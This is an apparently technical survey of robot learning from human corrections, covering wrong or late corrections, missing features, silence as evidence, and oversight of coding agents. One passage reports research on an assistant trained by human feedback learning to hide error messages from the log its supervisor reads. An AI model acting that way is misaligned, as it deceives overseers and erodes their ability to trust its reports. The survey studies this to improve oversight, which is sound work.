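| 4 s | 75% | 95% |
| 2 s | 50% | 90% |
| 1 s | 0% | 80% |

At one swing per second, an unpractised operator with perfect judgement pushes the wrong way every time, which does more harm than pushing at random. The middle column matches the formula for a rotated camera. For example, a half-second delay is an eighth of a four-second swing, or 45 degrees, and a camera rotated by 45 degrees also leaves 75% of corrections valid.

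The formula assumes that the operator pushes all the time, but someone giving corrections can wait for a good moment. The wrong pushes all come just after the load has crossed the centre. An operator who taps only when the load appears to be at its furthest point is right every time with a four-second swing, because the load is still on the same side when the tap arrives half a second later. With a two-second swing, the load is passing through the centre when the tap arrives. With a one-second swing, it has reached the opposite end, so waiting for the furthest point makes no difference and only predicting the load's position helps.

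Prediction is easier when the machine shows its plan. The red curve in the drone game lets the player respond to a collision a second or more ahead instead of to the drone's current position. The curve can't remove the delay entirely, because the plan may change while the player reaches for the key. A sudden gust of wind would also leave even a practiced player reacting to an outdated plan.

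## When the correction is right and the lesson learned is wrong

A person who always corrects a machine in the right direction can still teach it a false rule. The machine receives the direction without the reason behind it, and can account for that direction only with the features and weights its designer provided.

### Corrections made for comfort or speed

The safety learner of Xie and colleagues treats every correction as a response to danger, so it misinterprets corrections that people give for other reasons.

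A delivery robot drives down a corridor and chooses only its speed, u, in metres per second. Its task cost is (u − 2)², so without a safety constraint it would drive at 2 m/s. The constraint is g = u − L, where L is a speed limit it has to learn. It considers limits from 1 to 4 m/s and starts with the middle value, 2.5. With γ set to 1, the controller settles on 1.5 m/s, which leaves a margin of 1 m/s.

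A person making a phone call in the corridor taps "slower" because the motor is loud. They consider anything up to 3 m/s safe. The tap has a task gain of −1 and a safety change of +1, so with their limit it scores −1 + 1/1.5 = −0.33, which makes it a wrong correction under the formula. But if the quiet is worth +1 to them, the full score is +0.67 and the tap was sensible.

The learner has no term for noise. Slowing down widens the margin equally under every candidate limit, so the learner keeps a candidate only if its margin is no larger than the margin under the current guess. This rules out every limit above 2.5, including the true one. The safety inequality rules out limits of 1.5 and below, and the next guess is 2.0.

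The second results column below is for an impatient person who considers speeds above 2 m/s unsafe but taps "faster" because they are late. The urgent job is a later task with a preferred speed of 3 m/s.

| | "Slower", for quiet | "Faster", from impatience |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own speed limit | 3 | 2 |
| Limits the learner keeps | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| Next guess | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| New speed on the current job | 1.29 | 1.68 |
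| Speed on the urgent job, learned limit | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Speed on the urgent job, person's limit | 2.29 | 1.63 |

Both people get the change they asked for. The first ends up with an overcautious robot, which is a nuisance. The second sees nothing wrong, because 1.68 m/s is within their limit, but on the urgent job the robot drives at 2.41 m/s and exceeds that limit. Tapping "slower" at that point can't bring the learned limit back to 2 m/s, because the learner has discarded every value below 2.5 m/s.

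More corrections don't repair this error. If the motive stays the same, each further tap moves the rule farther from the truth.

The designer could instead add a comfort term to J and let the robot learn its weight. Corrections at different distances from danger would then help to separate the two motives, because the formula divides the safety change, but not the comfort gain, by the margin. Someone who taps "slower" as often in an empty corridor as next to a crowded table probably dislikes the noise. But the comfort weight and the safety weights would multiply each other in the direction inequality, so the cuts would no longer be flat, which the method for finding the centre of the hypothesis space requires them to be.

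Jin and colleagues avoid the confusion by putting everything the person cares about into one cost function. A correction meant to make the robot quieter is then valid evidence about that function, but the robot doesn't learn a separate safety rule that it could apply to an urgent job.

Mixed motives probably affected the real pouring test as well. In one lesson that Xie and colleagues illustrate, the arm could already pour water into the sink after three corrections, but the participant was unhappy with the height and angle of the pot and made two more. Those two may have been meant to prevent spills or to suit the participant's taste, but the learner used all five to update the safety constraint. Neither user study reports why participants made their corrections, so nobody knows how common mixed motives are.

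### Side effects of a push

Pushing a robot arm by hand usually changes several things at once. Someone who presses the arm down toward the table may also tilt the cup it is holding. The update rule for magnitude corrections shifts the weight of every feature that changed, so the robot learns from the tilt too.

Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers proposed a simple remedy in 2018. After each push, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

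To test this, Losey and colleagues had twelve people from the Berkeley campus teach a robot arm to carry a cup. Each person used every learning rule on two tasks. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers chose the desired motion and showed it to the participants beforehand. Because the researchers had chosen the motion, they knew the correct weights and could count how often an update went the wrong way.

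Updating one feature at a time led to significantly fewer wrong-way updates for both the cup angle and the table distance. When both features were wrong at the start, the final weights were also closer to the correct ones. When only the table distance was wrong, the robot was better at leaving the cup angle alone but learned the table distance less accurately, which Losey and colleagues call surprising. The two rules didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. Participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned when it updated one feature at a time, but they knew which rule it was using.

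An accidental movement can make a correction wrong even when the learner ignores the correction's size. In the pouring test of Xie and colleagues, a correction consists of six numbers, three for how the gripper moved and three for how it turned. The learner ignores their overall size, but the direction it uses still depends on their proportions. Suppose a person lowers the gripper by 5 centimetres, and lowering it scores +4 per metre. That part contributes +0.2. If they also accidentally turn it by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and turning it that way scores −3 per radian, that part contributes −0.3. The total is −0.1, so the correction is wrong even though lowering the gripper was right.

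Key presses have a milder side effect. Tapping Ctrl to lower the drone sacrifices progress toward the target, which makes more sense if the margin is small. The margin depends on all 20 weights, including the ten for sideways positions, so the tap also shifts the learner toward rules under which the drone's sideways position is dangerous, even though the player cared only about height. If the correction is valid, this does no lasting harm, because the cut keeps the player's own rule and later corrections can reverse the shift.

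Further pushes can also repair accidental tilts if the learner takes small steps and the tilts go both ways, since they tend to cancel out. They don't cancel if the shape of the arm makes everybody tilt the cup the same way. A learner that permanently discards rules can lose the right one after a single twist that reverses the score.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, have the robot track its uncertainty about each preference. In their example, a person pushes a coffee-carrying robot away from a laptop that sits near a table. A standard learner learns to avoid both. Their learner uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, to estimate the preference weights and the uncertainty in that estimate. The filter replaces the learning rate α in the usual update with a matrix that depends on how uncertain the current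 weights are, how noisy corrections tend to be and how strongly each weight affects the motion. The robot can then have low uncertainty about the laptop and high uncertainty about the table. It can avoid the table as a precaution, or set up a situation in which the next correction will show whether the person wants it to avoid the table.

Later work has mostly changed how much the robot infers from a correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together, since one push may make sense only when considered with another. One version of Wang's method requires only that the corrected path score higher on average than the planned one, so the corrected path can include an accidental change for the worse. This interpretation is safer, but it doesn't identify which change the person intended. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have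 repeated the one-feature comparison with directional corrections.

### When the robot lacks the relevant feature

Sometimes the person corrects something the robot doesn't measure. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that considers only the distance to the table, while the person keeps pushing to hold the mug upright. Each push happens to change the height a little. A standard learner treats these changes as deliberate, and the robot's motion starts to oscillate.

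Their method estimates how well the robot's features explain each push. It assumes that people don't waste effort, so a person who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. The robot compares the actual push, u, with the weakest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

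Here k is the number of values in the push, and λ sets how strongly people are assumed to dislike effort. A high β means the known features explain the push well.

In a simplified case, the robot's only feature is height and the person pushes with a force of 10 newtons. If the push is 10 degrees off vertical, a straight downward push of 9.85 newtons would have had the same effect on height, and the squares of the two forces differ by about 3. If it is 60 degrees off, 5 newtons would have been enough, and the squares differ by 75. The second push therefore gets a β about 25 times lower. The robot converts β into a probability that its features can explain the push and scales its update accordingly, so the weights barely change when that probability is near zero.

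To test the measure, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people, each told to correct a particular feature. They analysed the same pushes with different features removed from the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the intended feature was on the list. When it was missing, the pushes still changed the remaining features enough to mislead a standard learner.

Another 12 people then taught the robot in real time. The robot had the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired motion with the new method than with the standard one. When the feature was present, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That fits the method, which limits the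 damage from a missing feature but doesn't learn the feature.

More corrections therefore don't repair the error, though varied ones make it easier to detect. In a related test with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. It was less confident when it considered all 12 demonstrations, because other people had ignored the laptop.

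Bobu and colleagues also point out that low confidence doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has a wrong model of how people push. A more flexible set of rules makes these problems harder to detect, because some rule will explain almost any single push. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* makes no prior assumptions about the task, which reduces the risk of leaving out a feature but doesn't make detection easier.

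The method doesn't transfer easily to a keyboard. A person pushing a robot arm can choose any angle, so an odd angle is informative. A drone player has only six steering keys, so an inefficient correction may just mean that no key matched what they wanted.

### What the edge-of-the-box test can detect

Xie and colleagues test for misspecification differently, by checking whether the remaining candidates shrink toward the edge of the learner's starting box. The candidates shrink this way if every correction is valid but every rule the person would accept lies outside the box.

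The proof is geometric. Valid corrections never remove the person's acceptable rules, even if these lie outside the box. Because the cuts are flat, any rule on a straight line between two surviving rules also survives. If a candidate in the interior of the box survived every cut, so would all the lines from it to the ball of acceptable rules outside. These lines fill a solid region that lies partly inside the box. But the cuts shrink the volume left in the box toward zero, so no interior candidate can survive them all. In practice, the learner reports a probable misspecification if any weight in its final guess is within a small preset distance of the box's edge.

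Xie and colleagues tried this on the pendulum. They limited both weights to between −1 and 0.8, which excluded one of the true weights (0.6 and 1). The guess moved steadily toward the edge of that range, and the run stopped after seven corrections. Their formula gives a limit of 12 corrections for a range of this size, and they don't explain why the run ended earlier. They show a single run, with corrections from a program that made no mistakes, so it doesn't indicate how often the test would raise a false alarm when people give the corrections.

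The corridor robot shows that the test can go wrong in both directions. The robot's box is the range of speed limits from 1 to 4 m/s. If the impatient person keeps tapping "faster", the robot's guess at the limit rises from 2.5 to 3.25, then 3.63, and reaches 3.95 after five taps. The test would probably report that the box is too small, although the person's limit of 2 was inside it from the start. The robot is slow because of J, which keeps it below about 1.8 m/s on this job under any limit in the range. Widening the box would let the learned limit climb even higher.

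If the person on the phone keeps tapping "slower", the guess falls toward 1.5 and stops there, because the first safety inequality removed every value below it. Since 1.5 is well away from the edge, the test does not trigger, even though the first tap removed the person's true limit.

The test therefore can't distinguish a box that is too small from a run of wrong corrections. The proof covers only valid corrections, and it shows that misspecification leads to the edge, but not that every guess at the edge comes from misspecification. Repeating the lesson with a wider box would better distinguish the two. The pendulum's guess should then settle near the true weights, while the impatient person's guess would move toward the new edge. More corrections inside the old box can't help in either case.

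This test handles a missing feature less well, because there may be no weights, inside or outside the box, that match what the person wants. The corrections may then contradict each other, but the learner never runs out of candidates, because each cut passes through a guess in the interior of the remaining space and always leaves some on the side it keeps. The cutting procedure has no equivalent of β in Bobu and colleagues' method, which drops to warn the designer that the corrections don't fit together.

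### A gate learned only along its top edge

In the drone game, a learner can miss most of the safety rule even when every correction it receives is valid. The targets are all above the gate, so the drone is always climbing as it approaches the gate, and most corrections push the drone down, away from the top bar.

When Xie and colleagues plotted the average of the learned rules, the safe region matched only the top edge of the gate. The corrections had not addressed the lower edge. The researchers expect the drone to fail if it has to reach a target below the gate, but they don't report testing this.

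The shape of the features explains why corrections near the top reveal so little about the bottom. Each feature has its greatest value when the path goes straight through its spot and fades with distance d in proportion to

$$e^{-(0.45\,d)^2}$$

About 82% of the value remains at a distance of 1 metre, but only about 4% remains at 4 metres. A correction to a path 4 metres above a spot therefore barely restricts the weight for that spot.

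The 89.3% success rate couldn't reveal this gap because it counted only flights to high targets. It measures how often the machine climbed through the gate, not whether it learned where the gate was. The pouring test was even narrower, since the arm always moved between the same two points.

Corrections from different tasks would repair this error. Another hundred flights to high targets would add little, but a few flights to low targets would produce corrections near the bottom bar. Valid corrections never rule out the right rule, so the machine can still learn it from later corrections. Xie and colleagues recommend more varied tasks for this reason.

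Losey and O'Malley's robot can calculate, before anyone corrects it, which starting position or arrangement of objects would reduce its uncertainty most, so the designer doesn't have to guess which tasks to add. A cutting learner could similarly find the weights that still have the widest range and choose targets that take the drone past the places those weights affect. In the drone game, that would probably mean a low target early in the lesson, while the player is still watching with a hand on the emergency stop.

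## Late corrections, missing corrections and hazards the person cannot see

The direction assumption covers only the corrections that people give. A supervisor also decides whether and when to correct, and can react only to what they can see. Some learners make inferences from the timing of a correction, and some from its absence.

### The right direction, too late

The safety inequality in the cutting method discards every candidate rule under which the plan being corrected was unsafe. This inference can be wrong. The corridor robot at first plans to drive at 1.5 m/s. Suppose the person considers anything above 1.1 m/s unsafe and taps "slower". The method then discards the person's actual rule, because the 1.5 m/s plan was unsafe under it.

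The direction is right, but the cuts are the same as for the person on the phone, so the learner keeps only limits between 1.5 and 2.5. The safety inequality has removed the person's limit, and further taps can't restore it. Three taps bring the robot below 1.1 m/s on the current job, so the lesson looks like a success. On the urgent job, the robot will then always drive at 1.2 m/s or more, compared with 0.87 m/s under the person's limit.

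The robot's first plan in this example already broke the person's limit, so no correction could have come in time, however quickly the person reacted. A cautious starting guess avoids this, and Xie and colleagues used one in both games. In the pendulum simulation the starting guess was risky, but the program reset the pendulum whenever it broke the true limit. The simulations therefore tested corrections close to the limit but not beyond it.

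Dropping the safety inequality would help in the corridor, where the learner would keep the limits from 1 to 2.5 and guess 1.75 next. The published bound on the number of corrections wouldn't change, since its proof depends only on the volume that the direction inequality removes. However, the direction assumption is undefined for a plan that is already unsafe, so it can't guarantee that the direction inequality will keep the person's rule when they correct such a plan.

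### Is a plan that will hit the gate still safe?

Suppose the red curve in the drone game runs into the top bar, and the player taps Ctrl while the drone is still well short of the gate. This correction is prompt and sensible.

The safety inequality, however, tests the plan, not the drone's current position. If the player's own rule classifies every plan that hits the bar as unsafe, the tap removes that rule, and the colliding plan is acceptable under all the rules that remain.

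How often this happens depends on which part of the plan the constraint g looks at, and Xie and colleagues made different choices for each system:

| System | Part of the plan that g scores | A collision one second ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | The next step | Doesn't count yet |
| Arm game | From now to 0.4 seconds ahead | Doesn't count yet |
| Drone game | From step 5 onward, with later steps counting less | Counts if it falls at step 5 or later |

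With the pendulum and the arm, someone who corrects early enough satisfies the inequality, because g doesn't yet include the collision. With the drone, g covers the same stretch where the player sees the problem. Each step counts 10% less than the one before, so a collision at step 20 has about a fifth of the weight of one at step 5. A plan whose late steps clip the bar may therefore still count as safe. A player who taps as soon as the curve touches the bar fits the premise better than one who waits to be sure.

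Players nevertheless succeeded in 89% of drone lessons. The large γ probably helped, because it keeps the drone well inside its learned boundary, even if that boundary is in the wrong place.

Xie and colleagues offer another reading, in which everything before an emergency stop counts as safe. That makes the premise true by definition, but g then no longer separates plans that hit the gate from plans that miss it. The stop also becomes the only input that marks a plan as unsafe, and their learner removes no candidates after a stop. The learner could add the opposite inequality, that g is zero or greater for the stopped plan, which is also a flat cut. In the drone game this would need a separate key, because Enter also switches targets and players may press it just for that.

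### When people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured what prompts people to intervene. Eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, and took over with a joystick-like device when they saw fit. The researchers separately trained a reference controller for each task and used it to estimate how close the robot was to success at every moment and how good any action was.

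The robot's actions were almost equally good at moments when people intervened and moments when they did not. Its progress over the preceding steps did differ, because people tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost progress. This may partly reflect the study's design, in which participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

Even with this knowledge, the timing of interventions was hard to predict. A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of them, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. Random guessing at the correct overall rate scored 8.4% on both measures. A learner therefore can't infer much from the exact moment of a correction.

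In the drone game, the drone hangs back at first, so the first corrections in a lesson may come from players who want it to get moving. The plan is still safe when these corrections arrive, so the safety inequality holds, but the learner misinterprets the players' motive.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured something close to the share of valid corrections. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from success than it was at the start of the takeover. A learner with permanent cuts needs corrections to be valid much more often than this. But these figures describe takeovers, and they measure progress on the task rather than safety. They may also understate how good the corrections were, since a person who reaches for an object from the left scores badly if the reference controller would reach from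 the right.

People also step in when they don't need to. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising a mobile robot, novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping, before intervening. One experienced participant intervened to save time and afterwards thought the robot would have corrected itself. A needless correction can still point in a valid direction, but a learner that treats every intervention as a sign of danger will become too cautious.

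### What silence means

The cutting method learns nothing from plans that nobody corrects. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat the absence of correction as evidence too. They assume that a person has a region of acceptable behaviour in mind, lets the robot act freely inside it, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. The learner gives every action in every state a score, Q, with low scores for good actions, and uses a threshold, B, to separate acceptable actions from bad ones.

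The two methods draw different conclusions from the same events:

| Event | Spencer and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person does nothing | Acceptable, so Q ≤ B | No conclusion |
| The moments before the person steps in | Bad, so Q > B | The plan was still safe, so g < 0 |
| The person's input | Better than any other action in that state | Valid direction |

Both conclusions in the middle row can be true, though they seem to contradict each other, if behaviour becomes unacceptable before it becomes unsafe. A passenger may grab the wheel because the car is drifting, long before it is about to leave the road. Problems arise when a designer uses the same boundary for unacceptable and unsafe behaviour.

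Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car. Like the drone, the car planned a short way ahead. The learner marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the plan was 15 steps long. They compared the method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the takeovers.

In a right turn with a human supervisor, the car trained with HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 steps of human control, compared with 311 for the car that also learned from the supervisor's silence. By the end of training, the car that learned from silence steered much more smoothly but drove slightly closer to obstacles, at 0.40 metres on average compared with 0.44. It learned from silence which driving the supervisor was content with, but these results show no sign that it learned to keep a wider margin.

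The supervisor in that test had trained to intervene consistently. Spencer and colleagues also simulated other kinds of supervisor. A supervisor who intervened too readily had to do more of the driving, and one who was too passive gave the learner too little to learn from. When the supervisor judged similar-looking situations differently, the learner's performance levelled off below the supervisor's.

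A supervisor may also withhold corrections deliberately. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a protocol in which the supervisor guides the robot fully for the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the supervisor leaves it alone until time runs out, so that it can explore. A learner that treated missing corrections as approval would count some of the robot's worst behaviour as acceptable.

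Other supervisors miss things or stop giving feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) models both, with a probability that feedback arrives and a time after which it stops for good. Earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback ended. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's praise and criticism of an action depend on how the learner currently behaves. Their silence may depend on it too. A supervisor might say nothing about a clumsy approach to the gate in the first minute but correct it in the tenth.

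A probability model can treat silence as weak evidence instead of approval. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who can only stop the machine. Their formula for the chance of a stop is

$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - e^{-\alpha D}, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

Here c is the danger t steps ahead, and D is the total danger the person expects. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant danger count less, and it has a different meaning from the γ in the cutting method. A larger α or γ means the person is more cautious.

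Poletti and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.8 for their simulated teacher. With those values and a single hazard with a danger of 1, the chance of a stop is 10% when the machine is ten steps away, 40% at three steps and 63% on arrival. The teacher therefore has a 37% chance of staying silent at the step when the machine reaches the hazard.

Suppose the learner thinks a spot is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and the person doesn't stop the machine from entering it. The learner's probability of danger falls from 50% to 27%, or only to 41% if the person looks away half the time. A cutting learner that treated silence as approval would rule out the danger completely and couldn't undo this later.

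In simulation, the agent that learned from stops earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without them. This was an easy test because the simulated teacher followed the same formula that the learner assumed. Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos and say whether and when they would stop the agent. In three of the four videos with published comparisons, the typical human stopping time was close to the model's for at least one value of γ. That supports the general shape of the model, although γ could differ between videos.

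### A hazard outside the camera's view

Silence and corrections are both misleading when the person can't see the danger. For example, a robot might drive along a loading dock 3 metres wide, with shelves on the left and an unguarded drop on the right, while its supervisor watches through a camera that shows the shelves but not the drop.

The robot plans to pass 1.8 metres from the shelves, which leaves 1.2 metres to a drop that the supervisor's screen doesn't show. The supervisor can see the shelves, wants the robot to stay 2.5 metres from them, and keeps tapping "right". Each tap moves the robot closer to the drop, and the supervisor stops only when the robot's path is half a metre from it.

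All these corrections are valid under the formula, because it defines validity by the person's own idea of what is safe. The cutting method would learn that idea efficiently, and its mathematical guarantee would hold. Averaging over more taps, or over ten supervisors with the same camera, would give the same wrong answer. The test for misspecification would detect nothing unusual as long as the supervisor's rule lay inside the starting box.

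Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of a related problem. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and the learner trains to produce what they prefer. The person sees only an observation o and has to guess what really happened. The value the person assigns is then an average over the possibilities:

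$$G_{obs}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, and B(s | o) is how likely the person thinks that sequence is, given the observation o.

In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a person reads. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −5 with the error visible and −6 with it hidden, while not attempting the installation is worth 0. A person who sees no message, and thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried, values the result at −3. This is higher than the −5 for a visible error, so the person's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding an error is rated worse than showing it only if the person is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

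Lang and colleagues prove that this is part of a general pattern, assuming that the same situation always produces the same observation. Suppose training leads to a policy that looks best to the person but isn't, while a truly best policy looks worse. Then the person must overestimate the trained policy more than the best one (deceptive inflation), or the trained policy must do worse at the task to avoid looking worse than it is (overjustification), or both. An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it fills the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work.

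The theorem is about comparisons and doesn't apply directly to corrections. The loading dock has a simpler version of the problem, since the robot isn't being trained to look good. But in both cases the learner fits what the person believes instead of what is true, and more feedback doesn't help.

Modeling what the person can see helps only up to a point. If two outcomes always look identical to the person, the learner can infer from the feedback only the average value the person places on them. A learner that knew about the camera could tell that the taps contained no information about the drop, but it still couldn't work out how far from the edge the supervisor would want it to stay. In four small experiments with a simulated person, a learner with the right model of that person's view found the best policy three times, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

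Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) doesn't require the learner to. The learner needs only a belief model that can represent everything the true one could. For example, if a person values mirror-image situations equally, it is enough to assume that the value doesn't depend on left and right. This work is also theoretical. A simpler precaution for a robot is to record what was on the person's screen and infer nothing about anything off screen from a lack of corrections.

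### Corrections to software agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on a user's instructions, give people the same difficulty as the software assistant because much of the work happens out of sight. Researchers have many records of how people supervise these agents, and corrections are common.

*SWE-chat* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. After roughly 46% of prompts, users waited for the agent to finish and then objected to its work. So around nine in ten objections came after the agent had acted. A learner that assumed everything was still safe at the time of a correction would have little support for that assumption here, although users can often restore an earlier version of their code.

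Most of these objections don't seem to be about danger. The developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) intervened mainly when an agent strayed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Safety came up more clearly when they said where they wanted the agent to pause. Among respondents, 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

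"Direction" and "safer state" are much less well defined for a coding agent than for a drone. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a user's corrections, interruptions and changes of task as pushback, and a question that doubts one of the agent's choices can also count. Unlike a directional key, "Use the other library" has no opposite, and there is no gradient to compare it with. The 50% chance level no longer applies, because nobody can define half of all possible instructions.

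What counts as safer is also unclear. A change can protect a database while breaking a feature, and an instruction such as "skip the tests and publish it" is a clear correction that probably adds risk. People may also form their preferences during the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine their requests as they go. The 46% figure therefore measures how often people object, not how often their objections make the result safer.

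A closer equivalent of the drone test would grade the possible harm before and after each correction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used such a scale, from 0 for a fully reversible local change to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, but applied it to whole sessions rather than individual corrections.

### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code can require permission before each command, so users must approve it explicitly and their silence doesn't count as approval. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

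In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

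Experience seems to change how people supervise, not just how much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. They may also give the agent longer tasks, with more chances to go wrong in each turn. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions they missed.

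For a learner, an approval can be weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and people approve every harmless one. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, an approval lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.87%. An approval given after 50 requests lowers it only to about 0.95%.

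## Learners built to tolerate wrong corrections

A mistaken approval does little harm if it shifts a probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. A cutting learner lacks this protection because it treats every correction as proof and discards whatever contradicts it. Several groups have designed learners that allow for mistakes, each based on a guess about what kind of mistakes people make.

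### Averaging and slack

Xie and colleagues suggest averaging several corrections before each cut, which works if the mistakes differ from one correction to the next. In the earlier pouring example, lowering the gripper scored +0.2 and accidentally turning it scored −0.3, so the push scored −0.1 overall. Suppose the person pushes again and the gripper turns the opposite way, so the second push scores +0.5. The average push lowers the gripper without turning it and scores +0.2, so the learner makes a valid cut even though the first push was wrong. If the shape of the arm makes the gripper turn the same way every time, the average stays at −0.1 no matter how many times the person pushes.

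Averaging also makes learning less safe, because the robot has to keep using the rule the person objects to while it collects more corrections. That is acceptable in a game where a flight can be repeated, but less so when a real robot is heading toward someone. The algorithm in the user studies cut after every correction, so the results don't show how many failures averaging would have prevented.

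The other proposal adds a slack term, ε, to the direction assumption:

$$\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla B \rangle + \varepsilon \ge 0$$

With ε above zero, the learner keeps a candidate even if the correction scores slightly below zero under it. Xie and colleagues leave this to future work, but the earlier examples show roughly how it would work. With ε at 0.5, the learner would tolerate the cautious tap on Ctrl at a margin of 2, which scored −0.5, but not the tap on Shift at a margin of 0.5, which scored −1. The formula divides the safety change by the margin, so the same slip scores worse the closer the plan is to danger. A fixed ε therefore protects the person's rule from overcautious taps in open air, but offers little protection from slips next to the gate.

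The pendulum example shows that more slack doesn't solve the problem. Leaving out a factor common to all the scores, the mistaken tap toward more torque scores −10.2 under the true weights, so tolerating it requires a slack of at least 10.2. After the correct tap toward less torque, no candidate in the starting square scores below −0.3, so any slack above 0.3 would stop that tap from removing any candidates through the direction inequality. Even with a smaller slack, the cut no longer passes through the current guess, so the limit on the number of corrections no longer follows from the published proof.

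### Keeping rules that fail a few tests

In their 2025 paper on preferences, Xie and colleagues count agreements instead. The person answers a batch of N questions, each about which of two motions is better. Every candidate reward function gets one vote for each answer it agrees with, and the learner keeps it if

$$V(\theta) \ge \lfloor (1 - q)\,N \rfloor$$

Here V is the number of votes, q is the share of wrong answers the designer allows for, and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten answers and q at 20%, eight agreements are enough to keep a reward function. The true reward function is therefore kept as long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers, and the learner does not need to identify the wrong ones.

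The reward functions in this method are neural networks, so the cuts are curved and the learner can't compute the centre of what remains. Instead, it keeps a sample of 16 networks that pass the test and acts on their average. It asks only about pairs of motions on which at least five of the 16 disagree with the rest.

A program with access to the true reward function answered the questions, and the researchers flipped some of its answers at random. They compared the method with the reward learning from PEBBLE, an established preference-based method. The table gives each learner's score as a percentage of the score achieved with the true reward function, averaged over five runs.

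| Task | Learner | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Batch cutting | 93 | 92 | 88 | 75 |
| | PEBBLE | 96 | 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | Batch cutting | 97 | 93 | 95 | 88 |
| | PEBBLE | 94 | 89 | 85 | 59 |
| Humanoid standing up | Batch cutting | 64 | 70 | 56 | 51 |
| | PEBBLE | 51 | 41 | 40 | 33 |

The batch method's advantage over PEBBLE is large on the pole task and smaller on the others. When a four-legged robot had to stand up on its back feet, wrong answers lowered the batch method's score from −44 to −76 and PEBBLE's from −62 to −101. The true reward function scores −31 on this task. The paper gives the error rate for this test as 10% in one place and 20% in another.

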